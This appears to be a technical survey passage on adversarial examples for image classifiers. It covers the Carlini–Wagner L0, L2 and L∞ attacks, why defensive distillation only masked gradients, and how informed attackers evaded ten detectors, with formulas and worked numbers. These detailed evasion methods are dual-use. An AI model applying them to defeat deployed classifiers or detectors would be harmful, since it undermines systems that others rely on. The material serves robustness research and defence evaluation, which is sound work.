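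In the two-pixel network of the previous section, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the image is (0.6, 0.5). The L2 attack changes the pixels by −0.216 and −0.288. Given the gradients of 3 and 4, these changes lower the margin by 0.648 and 1.152, which add up to the original 1.8. The L0 attack freezes the first pixel, which contributes less, and runs the L2 attack again, which now reaches the boundary by lowering the second pixel by 0.45, to 0.05. Freezing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the L0 answer is one pixel.

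Freezing the second pixel first would have led to a worse answer. Changing the first pixel alone, even to 0, produces a tie at best, so the attack would have stopped with both pixels changed. The printed rule, read literally, would freeze the second, more useful pixel, because it picks the smallest value of gᵢ·δᵢ and both products are negative here. Carlini and Wagner's explanation makes clear that they mean the smallest reduction in f.

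Each round starts from the previous round's solution, because freezing one more pixel usually changes it very little. This makes the L0 attack about as fast as a single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is much slower on ImageNet. The constant c starts at a low value such as 10⁻⁴ and doubles after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰.

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack from Papernot and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. Carlini and Wagner argue that elimination is better informed, because it uses a complete solution to identify the pixels that contributed little, while JSMA must add pixels before it is clear which ones will become useful. Elimination is still greedy and never frees a frozen pixel, so a smaller set of changed pixels may exist. Carlini and Farid later used a variant of the L0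 attack on a forensic classifier.

The σ-zero attack avoids the loop by replacing the count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can lower directly, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each step, the attack also resets the smallest changes to exactly zero. It keeps Carlini and Wagner's logit difference as its loss. For colour images, its counts are not directly comparable with theirs, because it counts a pixel's three colour values separately and they count the pixel once.

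### The L∞ attack

Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious objective, c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, with very poor results. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. Only the larger change affects the L∞ distance, so the gradient of the distance term reduces that change and does nothing to stop the other from growing. One step later the changes might be 0.49 and 0.51, and only the second pixel is penalized. Gradient descent soon gets stuck alternating between the two.

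The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ at 0.4, both pixels in the example incur a penalty, so the gradient reduces both changes at once. (The printed formula has δᵢ where it needs |δᵢ|; without the absolute value, darkening a pixel would incur no penalty.) The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any change. If every change ends a round below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. It chooses c by doubling, as the L0 attack does.

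For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give an exact formula for the smallest L∞ change: the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-pixel network this is 1.8/7, or about 0.257, and both pixels darken by that amount. A solution still exists after 12 reductions, when τ is 0.282, but not after 13, when τ is 0.254. The last image to pass therefore has a largest change between 0.257 and 0.282. Because each reduction lowers τ by 10%, the result can be up to 11% above the minimum even if every round works perfectly.

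The ideal answers for the three distances are all different:

| Distance minimised | New image | Pixels changed | L2 distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.384, 0.212) | 2 | 0.360 | 0.288 |
| L∞ | (0.343, 0.243) | 2 | 0.364 | 0.257 |
| L0 | (0.600, 0.050) | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The choice of distance can decide whether a defence appears to work. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) tests simple image filters, including one that turns every MNIST pixel fully black or fully white. With that filter, the network's accuracy against targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks not adapted to it was 100% for L∞, 66% to 83% for L2 and 0% for L0. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the cutoff at 0.5, but the L0 attack changes a few pixels almost completely. Carlini and Wagner had advised defenders to focus on L2 distance, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop the other two.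 These results suggest that the advice is unsafe, at least when the attacks are not adapted to the defence.

### The 2017 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The results are from 2017 and apply to networks of that time.

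Carlini and Wagner tested the older attacks under fairly generous conditions. For fast gradient sign and iterative gradient sign (the repeated version from Kurakin and colleagues), they searched for the smallest ε that worked. They also counted an attack as successful however large a change it needed. They ran two versions of JSMA, one using logits and the other probabilities.

The table gives mean distances for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest, in that order. Each mean covers only successful attacks. The success rate is 100% unless a different figure appears in brackets.

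| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| **L0** | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 / 56 / 180 (98%) | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |
| **L2** | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 |
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| **L∞** | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 |
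| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) / never | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) / 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 |

The L0 attack had the clearest advantage over earlier attacks. For a random target on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels, while JSMA changed 45 to 56. Papernot and colleagues had reported about 32 for JSMA, but on a different network and with a limit on the number of changed pixels.

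For L2, DeepFool's perturbations were five times as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 times as long on MNIST. The MNIST result falls short of the 2-to-10-fold improvement that Carlini and Wagner claim for their L0 and L2 attacks. An earlier version of their paper compared the L2 attack with L-BFGS instead. For random targets on MNIST, the mean distance was 3.24 for L-BFGS and 1.51 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In those tests, starting the L2 attack from several random points shortened its perturbations by 12% on average.

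The L∞ attack improved mainly on the success rate of the single-step method, fast gradient sign, which reached a random target only about half the time and almost never reached the hardest one. Iterative gradient sign always succeeded on these two datasets, and in most cases its perturbations were only slightly larger than those of the L∞ attack. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign's perturbations were smaller (0.0078, against 0.0092 for the L∞ attack), although Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset.

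On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations were 2.8 times as long as those of the L2 attack, and fast gradient sign almost never reached a chosen target:

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.91 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
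| Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | never |
| Iterative gradient sign, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

The untargeted L0 attack changes 48 pixels, about 0.05% of the 299 by 299 pixel images that Inception v3 takes. JSMA is missing from the table because it considers pairs of values, and images of this size would give it about 70 billion combinations at every step. Carlini and Wagner recorded its success rate as 0%, but that figure reflects how much computation the search needs more than any failure to find adversarial examples. In the earlier version of the paper, a modified untargeted JSMA succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images and changed 109 pixels on average, while their own attack changed 45.5.

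All three L∞ attacks scored 0.004 in the untargeted test because they had reached the smallest change the file format can store, one brightness level out of 255 (0.0039).

Carlini and Wagner report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by a single level, too little for anyone to see. But their averages suggest that this did not work for every image and target, since the mean distortion for a random target was 0.006, or about one and a half levels.

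They also started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues did this with JSMA, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled the target digit. With the new attacks, none of the results was recognisable, because the earlier resemblance had come from changing more pixels than necessary.

### The cost

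Carlini and Wagner gave rough ratios of running times rather than exact figures, because they had written some of the attacks to process hundreds of images at once and others to process one at a time. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so running time would not stop an attacker who wanted to alter a single image.

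*Feature Squeezing* reports longer times, measured on 100 images per dataset with a single graphics card. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack took 225 seconds per image and the iterative method took 0.2 seconds. The L0 attack took 367 to 426 seconds, while JSMA took 8 to 14, and on ImageNet the L0 attack took 10 to 16 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L∞ attack, which had to produce a chosen label, while any wrong label was enough for the iterative method. The L2 attack was much faster than the other two, at 10 to 12 seconds on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was faster than DeepFool.

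These times matter more to a defender, who has to test many images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a follow-up paper, reports that the L0 and L∞ attacks take around two minutes per image, and limits its tests to 1,000 images per dataset for that reason. At that speed, running one of the attacks on 1,000 images takes about 33 hours.

Later attacks have far outperformed the L∞ attack. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, it was among the five worst L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 86.2% of images and scored 62.5 out of 100, just below fast gradient sign with a search over ε (62.9). APGD, a later variant of PGD, scored above 97. The benchmark's limit on passes through the network probably explains part of the gap, since the attack has to search for both c and τ. But on one defended network, a library's version of the attack succeeded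 on every image and scored only 0.6, because its perturbations were far larger than necessary. The benchmark also tested six L0 implementations, none of them of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The σ-zero attack ranked first among these, with 98.4.

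## Defensive distillation: why weaker attacks reported safety

Defensive distillation trains a neural network to resist adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that the method cut the success rate of their own attack, JSMA, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with their three new attacks and succeeded every time. The adversarial examples still existed, but most of the older attacks had missed them because the gradients they followed had rounded to zero.

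### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, the teacher, labels the training images with its class probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these soft labels instead of the original hard ones. A soft label carries more information. For a badly written 7 it might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, which reflects how alike the two digits look. (In recent work such as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a "distillation defense" is something else, a way to stop others from copying a model.)

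Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and added a temperature T to the softmax function:

softmax(Z, T)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. The defence has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high T such as 100.
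2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same T and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the same T.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to keep the network from overfitting its training images. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher T makes each probability change more slowly as a pixel changes. They argued that this lower sensitivity would remain when T was set back to 1, because the weights and the order of the classes stay the same.

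But training does not keep the logits fixed. The network can produce the same probabilities at T = 100 as at T = 1 by making its logits 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. The label also depends only on which logit is largest, and changing T after training does not affect that, so it cannot move a decision boundary or remove any adversarial examples.

### What the first tests measured

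The main test used 100 images from each dataset and all nine wrong labels for each image, which made 900 targeted attacks per network. JSMA could change at most 112 values per image. Its success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
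| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence reduced accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness as the average share of input values that an attacker must change. On MNIST, this share rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. These figures come from the perturbations that JSMA found, so they are only upper bounds.

Papernot and colleagues measured the average gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around those images. But they had run their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot store any positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of those gradients had probably rounded to zero.

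They acknowledged that the defence might be vulnerable to other attacks, including L-BFGS and fast gradient sign. But they did not expect an arms race, because they considered the existing attacks close to optimal against any model and could not see how an attacker would adapt to distillation.

### Gradients that round to zero

Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an MNIST network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

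Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than that of its only rival. The rival's probability is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If distillation makes both logits 100 times larger, the gap becomes 200 and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero, and the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1.

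The gradient vanishes as the wrong classes' probabilities approach zero. For cross-entropy on the correct label, the gradient with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, the gradients are −0.12 for the correct class and 0.12 for the other. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculated that in standard 32-bit software the correct class's gradient becomes zero once its logit leads by more than about 16.6, and the other classes' gradients become zero at about 88. At a gap of 200 every gradient is zero, so an attack such as fast gradient sign has no direction in which to move any pixel.

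Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for the failure of L-BFGS, DeepFool and the probability-based version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had run against their defence. For L-BFGS, the explanation depends on the software. A targeted attack uses the cross-entropy of the target class, and when that class trails by 200 logits, the exact gradient of this loss is close to −1. The gradient vanishes only if the program computes the probability first, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits would preserve it.

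An attacker who knows about the temperature can reverse this effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. The gap of 200 becomes 2 again, the rival class's probability returns to 0.12, and the classifier's predicted labels stay the same. L-BFGS then works again. It also works without this change if it uses Carlini and Wagner's loss on logits.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes the same fault in a CIFAR-10 defence published in 2019. PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective against this network because the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

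### Two failures with other causes

JSMA can also use logits, which do not round to zero, but this version failed on distilled networks too. It selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others, and it weights those other logits equally. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 makes no practical difference, because the class's probability is close to zero either way. Yet if a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA will not select it. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits.

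Distillation must also change the logits in some way other than scaling them, perhaps by making them vary more among the unlikely classes. If it only multiplied every logit by 100, all the effects that JSMA compares would also grow by a factor of 100, and the attack would choose the same pixels as before.

JSMA needed only small modifications to succeed against distilled networks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper that preceded their three attacks, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before taking gradients of the softmax, simplified the rule for choosing pixels, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of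 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

The failure of the fast gradient sign attack against distilled networks was harder to explain. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Vanishing gradients would explain this drop, but dividing the logits by T did not restore the attack, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

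Distilled networks still had adversarial examples within reach, so a lack of them does not explain why weaker attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack fooled a distilled MNIST network with a largest pixel change that averaged 0.14 for the easiest target and 0.25 for the hardest, both below 0.3. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot co-wrote, reports that even fast gradient sign could find such examples if the attacker ran it on an undistilled substitute network and transferred the results. This worked at all three temperatures tested, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls the underlying problem gradient masking, meaning that the defence deprives attackers of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

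### The new attacks on distilled networks

The Carlini–Wagner attacks use logits, so nothing rounds to zero. The larger logits make the loss 100 times larger, but the search for the constant c compensates. In the earlier two-pixel example, the L2 attack succeeded for any c above 0.144 and moved the image by 0.36. If every logit were 100 times larger, c would only have to exceed 0.00144, and the distance would still be 0.36.

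Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 and succeeded on every image under all three distances. These are the mean distances for a randomly chosen target:

| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That fairly describes the MNIST results, where the L2 distance rose by 25%, but it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. The changes to the images were still tiny, since an L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 255.

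Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. The average distance found by the L2 attack hardly changed, and its correlation with temperature was −0.05. This is the most informative result because it reproduces the original finding and shows that raising the temperature hindered JSMA without making the network more robust.

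Results from an attack that uses no gradients support the same conclusion. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. It uses only the network's predicted label, so the size of the logits doesn't affect it. Its typical perturbation was about 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign attack, which relies on gradients, failed on both distilled networks.

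### High-confidence examples that transfer

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second way, without using the distilled network's gradients. A robust defence also has to stop adversarial examples made on an undefended network from transferring to the defended one. An example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may well not cross another's, so they raised the confidence parameter κ.

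Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ ≈ 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The distilled network was therefore harder to fool by transfer, but not immune. This test is useful because it still works when a defence blocks gradients completely.

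### Two tests for later defences

Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a defence to do two things:

- Attack the defended network directly with a powerful attack, and establish robustness under L2 distance in particular.
- Create high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and show that they do not transfer to the defended one.

In their earlier short paper, Carlini and Wagner had also urged researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence.

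In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a version that keeps T at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image several times with some neurons randomly switched off. The more its logits vary across these runs, the more of the image's soft label goes to an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, direct and transferred attacks gave similar results, which suggests that the new version relied less on gradient masking. But an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

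*Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, no longer counts defensive distillation as a reliable defence on its own, but favourable results continue to appear. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports a 71% success rate for it against a range of attacks, in an experiment with 100 original images. In its example, an X-ray image that fools the original model does not fool the distilled one. This tests whether an attack transfers between the models, but provides little evidence about attacks aimed at the distilled model itself.

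*E-SMAD* (2026) combines several distilled networks and again finds that attacks do worse as the temperature rises. The fast gradient sign attack's success rate fell from 90.8% to 63.3% at temperatures of 10 to 19, and to 34.9% at temperatures of 20 to 29. Like Papernot and colleagues in 2015, the paper attributes this to smoother decision boundaries. But vanishing gradients could also lower the success rate, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right. Carlini and Wagner settled the question for the original defence by measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find at each temperature.

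## Attacking detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017 no defence could reliably classify adversarial examples correctly, so several research groups turned to detecting them, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag an altered input, without working out what the original showed. The system can then fall back on a safer option. For example, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggested in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that a partly autonomous machine could hand control to a person.

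In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) also argued on theoretical grounds that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Given enough samples, a statistical test can tell any two distributions apart, so they thought the arms race between attacks and defences was avoidable. But classifiers mislabel some ordinary images too, so an error doesn't prove that an input comes from another distribution. Even a real difference may be too small to show in a single image, or may be specific to one attack.

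Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade any of the ten, though evading two of them required noticeably larger changes to MNIST digits.

### Three attackers, three tests

The study tests detectors against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, runs the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on the unprotected classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker minimises a new loss that covers both classifier and detector. The limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the detector's parameters, attacks a substitute trained on separate data.

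The order of the tests saves work. If an attacker unaware of the detector can evade it, an informed one can too, and if a fully informed attacker fails, one with less information will also fail. The transfer test is therefore only worth running on a detector that stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one. All the attacks in the study were targeted, and Carlini and Wagner measured a detector's benefit by how much it raised the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example.

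### Second networks

Three of the ten detectors use a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues attacked their own classifier, labelled the resulting images "adversarial", and trained a new classifier with this extra class. On MNIST it flagged over 99.7% of fast gradient sign examples at ε = 0.2 or more, and 84% of JSMA examples.

When Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples from their own attack, it caught 98.5% of new examples made by an attacker who did not know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, where the original paper had not claimed the detector would work, it caught 70% of adversarial examples but also wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images.

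An informed attacker can run the L2 attack unchanged on the retrained network, because "adversarial" is one more class whose logit the target class's logit must exceed. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the mean distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, though these attacks require more computation.

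Gong, Wang and Ku left the classifier alone and trained a separate network to tell altered images from originals. It caught 98% of the unaware attacker's examples on MNIST. To attack two networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function G. Let Z_F be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and let Z_D be the second network's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. Then

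G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N
G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

The extra output is the highest logit multiplied by Z_D + 1. If Z_D is positive, the multiplier is above 1, so the extra output is the largest and G labels the image "adversarial". If Z_D is negative, the extra output falls below the highest logit and G's label matches the classifier's. An image that G assigns to the target class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the L2 attack can use G's outputs in place of the classifier's logits.

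Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, the target is dog, and Z_D is 0.5. The extra output is 1.5 × 4 = 6, so dog trails it by 3. If the attack changes the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1 and lowers Z_D to −0.2, the extra output becomes 0.8 × 3.1 = 2.48. Dog now has the highest of the four outputs, so the attack has succeeded.

G works only if the highest logit is positive, a condition that the paper doesn't state. With a highest logit of −2 and a Z_D of 0.5, the extra output would be −3, which is lower than the highest logit, so G would treat a flagged image as unflagged. Adding a large enough constant to every logit fixes this without changing any probability.

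Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, so a single value of c can work throughout the search, as it does with ordinary logits. The attack on G evaded the separate network every time, at a mean distance of 2.31, 13% more than without a detector. On CIFAR-10, the separate network and the extra-class method each increased the mean distance by less than 5%.

Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to a hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's reproduction, it detected 99% of examples from simple attacks (fast gradient sign and JSMA). When the attacker used the Carlini–Wagner attack without knowing about the detector, the best detector Carlini and Wagner could train had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. The informed attack on G defeated the detector completely. The mean distance from the original images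 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the perturbations were still too small to see.

Metzen and colleagues had already tried an informed attack, in which each step followed a weighted mix of the classifier's and the detector's gradients. With a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on the detector's gradient, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's fell below 30%. They then trained another version of the detector against a constantly updated attack of this kind, and its accuracy stayed above 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The ten-detector study describes only the first version. But the attack used to measure the 70% figure could change each colour value by only one brightness level, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

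### Principal components and the blank border of MNIST

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image by its coefficients along a set of directions, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. The last components normally account for very little of the variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that the coefficients of these last components varied unusually widely in adversarial images, and used that variance to detect them. The detector's AUC was between 0.92 and 1 on three datasets, against fast gradient sign and an iterative attack.

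They also tried an informed attack, with a penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which looked like good evidence for the defence.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the detector catches attackers on MNIST who are unaware of it, and investigated why. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger black square, so the pixels near the edge are almost always 0. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mainly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack isn't designed to avoid the border pixels, so it brightens some of them slightly, and the detector picks up the change. Hendrycks and Gimpel also divided each coefficient by its normal spread, which is nearly zero for these components. That would explain why every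 digit altered with the fast gradient sign method in their test lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average.

The blank border is a quirk of MNIST rather than a property of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. On MNIST, an informed attacker can evade the detector by changing only the earlier components. In their slides, Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to distinguish the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

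Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal instead used PCA to reduce each image to its first K components and trained the classifier on those, so that an attacker could no longer exploit the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such models on MNIST. The best, with 25 components, was nearly three times as robust as the same type of network with all 784. But these networks were fully connected, and almost any ordinary convolutional network was more robust and more accurate, even without a defence. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, it did not help.

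Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, moved the analysis to the hidden layers. They collected PCA coefficients, extreme values and percentiles from each convolutional layer and built a chain of linear classifiers, one per layer. According to Carlini and Wagner, the method treats an image as adversarial if any classifier flags it. Li and Li had discarded an earlier detector with over 99% accuracy because an attacker who knew about it could erase the traces it relied on in the last principal components. They expected the new detector to resist gradient-based attacks because its features have no usable gradient.

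That claim did not need to be tested, because an attack made without knowledge of the detector was enough to defeat it. The first stage had caught 80% of L-BFGS examples without any false alarms. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, it caught 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary images. False alarms accumulate along such a chain. Five independent stages that each flag 37% of ordinary images would together flag 90%. The full chain wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

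### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of samples are. The test compares the measured difference with those obtained after repeatedly shuffling the two sets together, to judge whether it is larger than chance would produce. On MNIST, 50 fast gradient sign examples or 100 JSMA examples were enough for the test to reject the batch every time. The test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial.

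Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on adversarial examples from their own attack, generated without knowledge of the test. It detected no significant difference between adversarial and natural images with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to work. This is a broad conclusion, since it rests on an approximate version of a single test.

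Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used kernel density to judge images one at a time. They measured how close the last hidden layer's output for an image was to its outputs for training images of the predicted class. Each of those training images adds exp(−d²/σ²) to the image's score, where d is the distance between the two outputs and σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. A low score suggests an adversarial example. Combined with the dropout method described below, kernel density gave an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10 across several attacks. These included the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, in a version not designed to evade the detector.

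On CIFAR-10, kernel density estimation failed even against the L2 attack that was not designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image, so by this measure it was more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the correct one. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92% of cases, but they used the L0 attack, much larger perturbations and a different network.

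On MNIST the detector did catch the unaware attacker. For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (f(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0))

Here f is the usual loss on logits, KDE(x′) is the kernel density of the altered image, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The added loss reaches zero once the image is, by this measure, at least as typical as half of the training set. As with softmax probabilities, the logarithm keeps the values in a range that gradient descent can handle. With σ = 1, distances of 1 and 3 give contributions of 0.37 and 0.0001, but their negative logarithms are 1 and 9. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then modifies it until it passes the detector, so each stage can use a different c.

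The attack worked, but the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. This was the study's largest increase on MNIST, though the same detector was useless on CIFAR-10.

### Randomness and blur

The other method of Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. The detector runs an image through the network many times with different neurons off and measures how much the class probabilities vary:

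U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half of the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, the detector detected 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples on MNIST, with under 1% false alarms. It also detected 75% of the unaware attacker's Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

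For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner first reused the function G that had worked before, replacing Z_D with U − τ, where τ is the threshold, and ran the L2 attack. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples.

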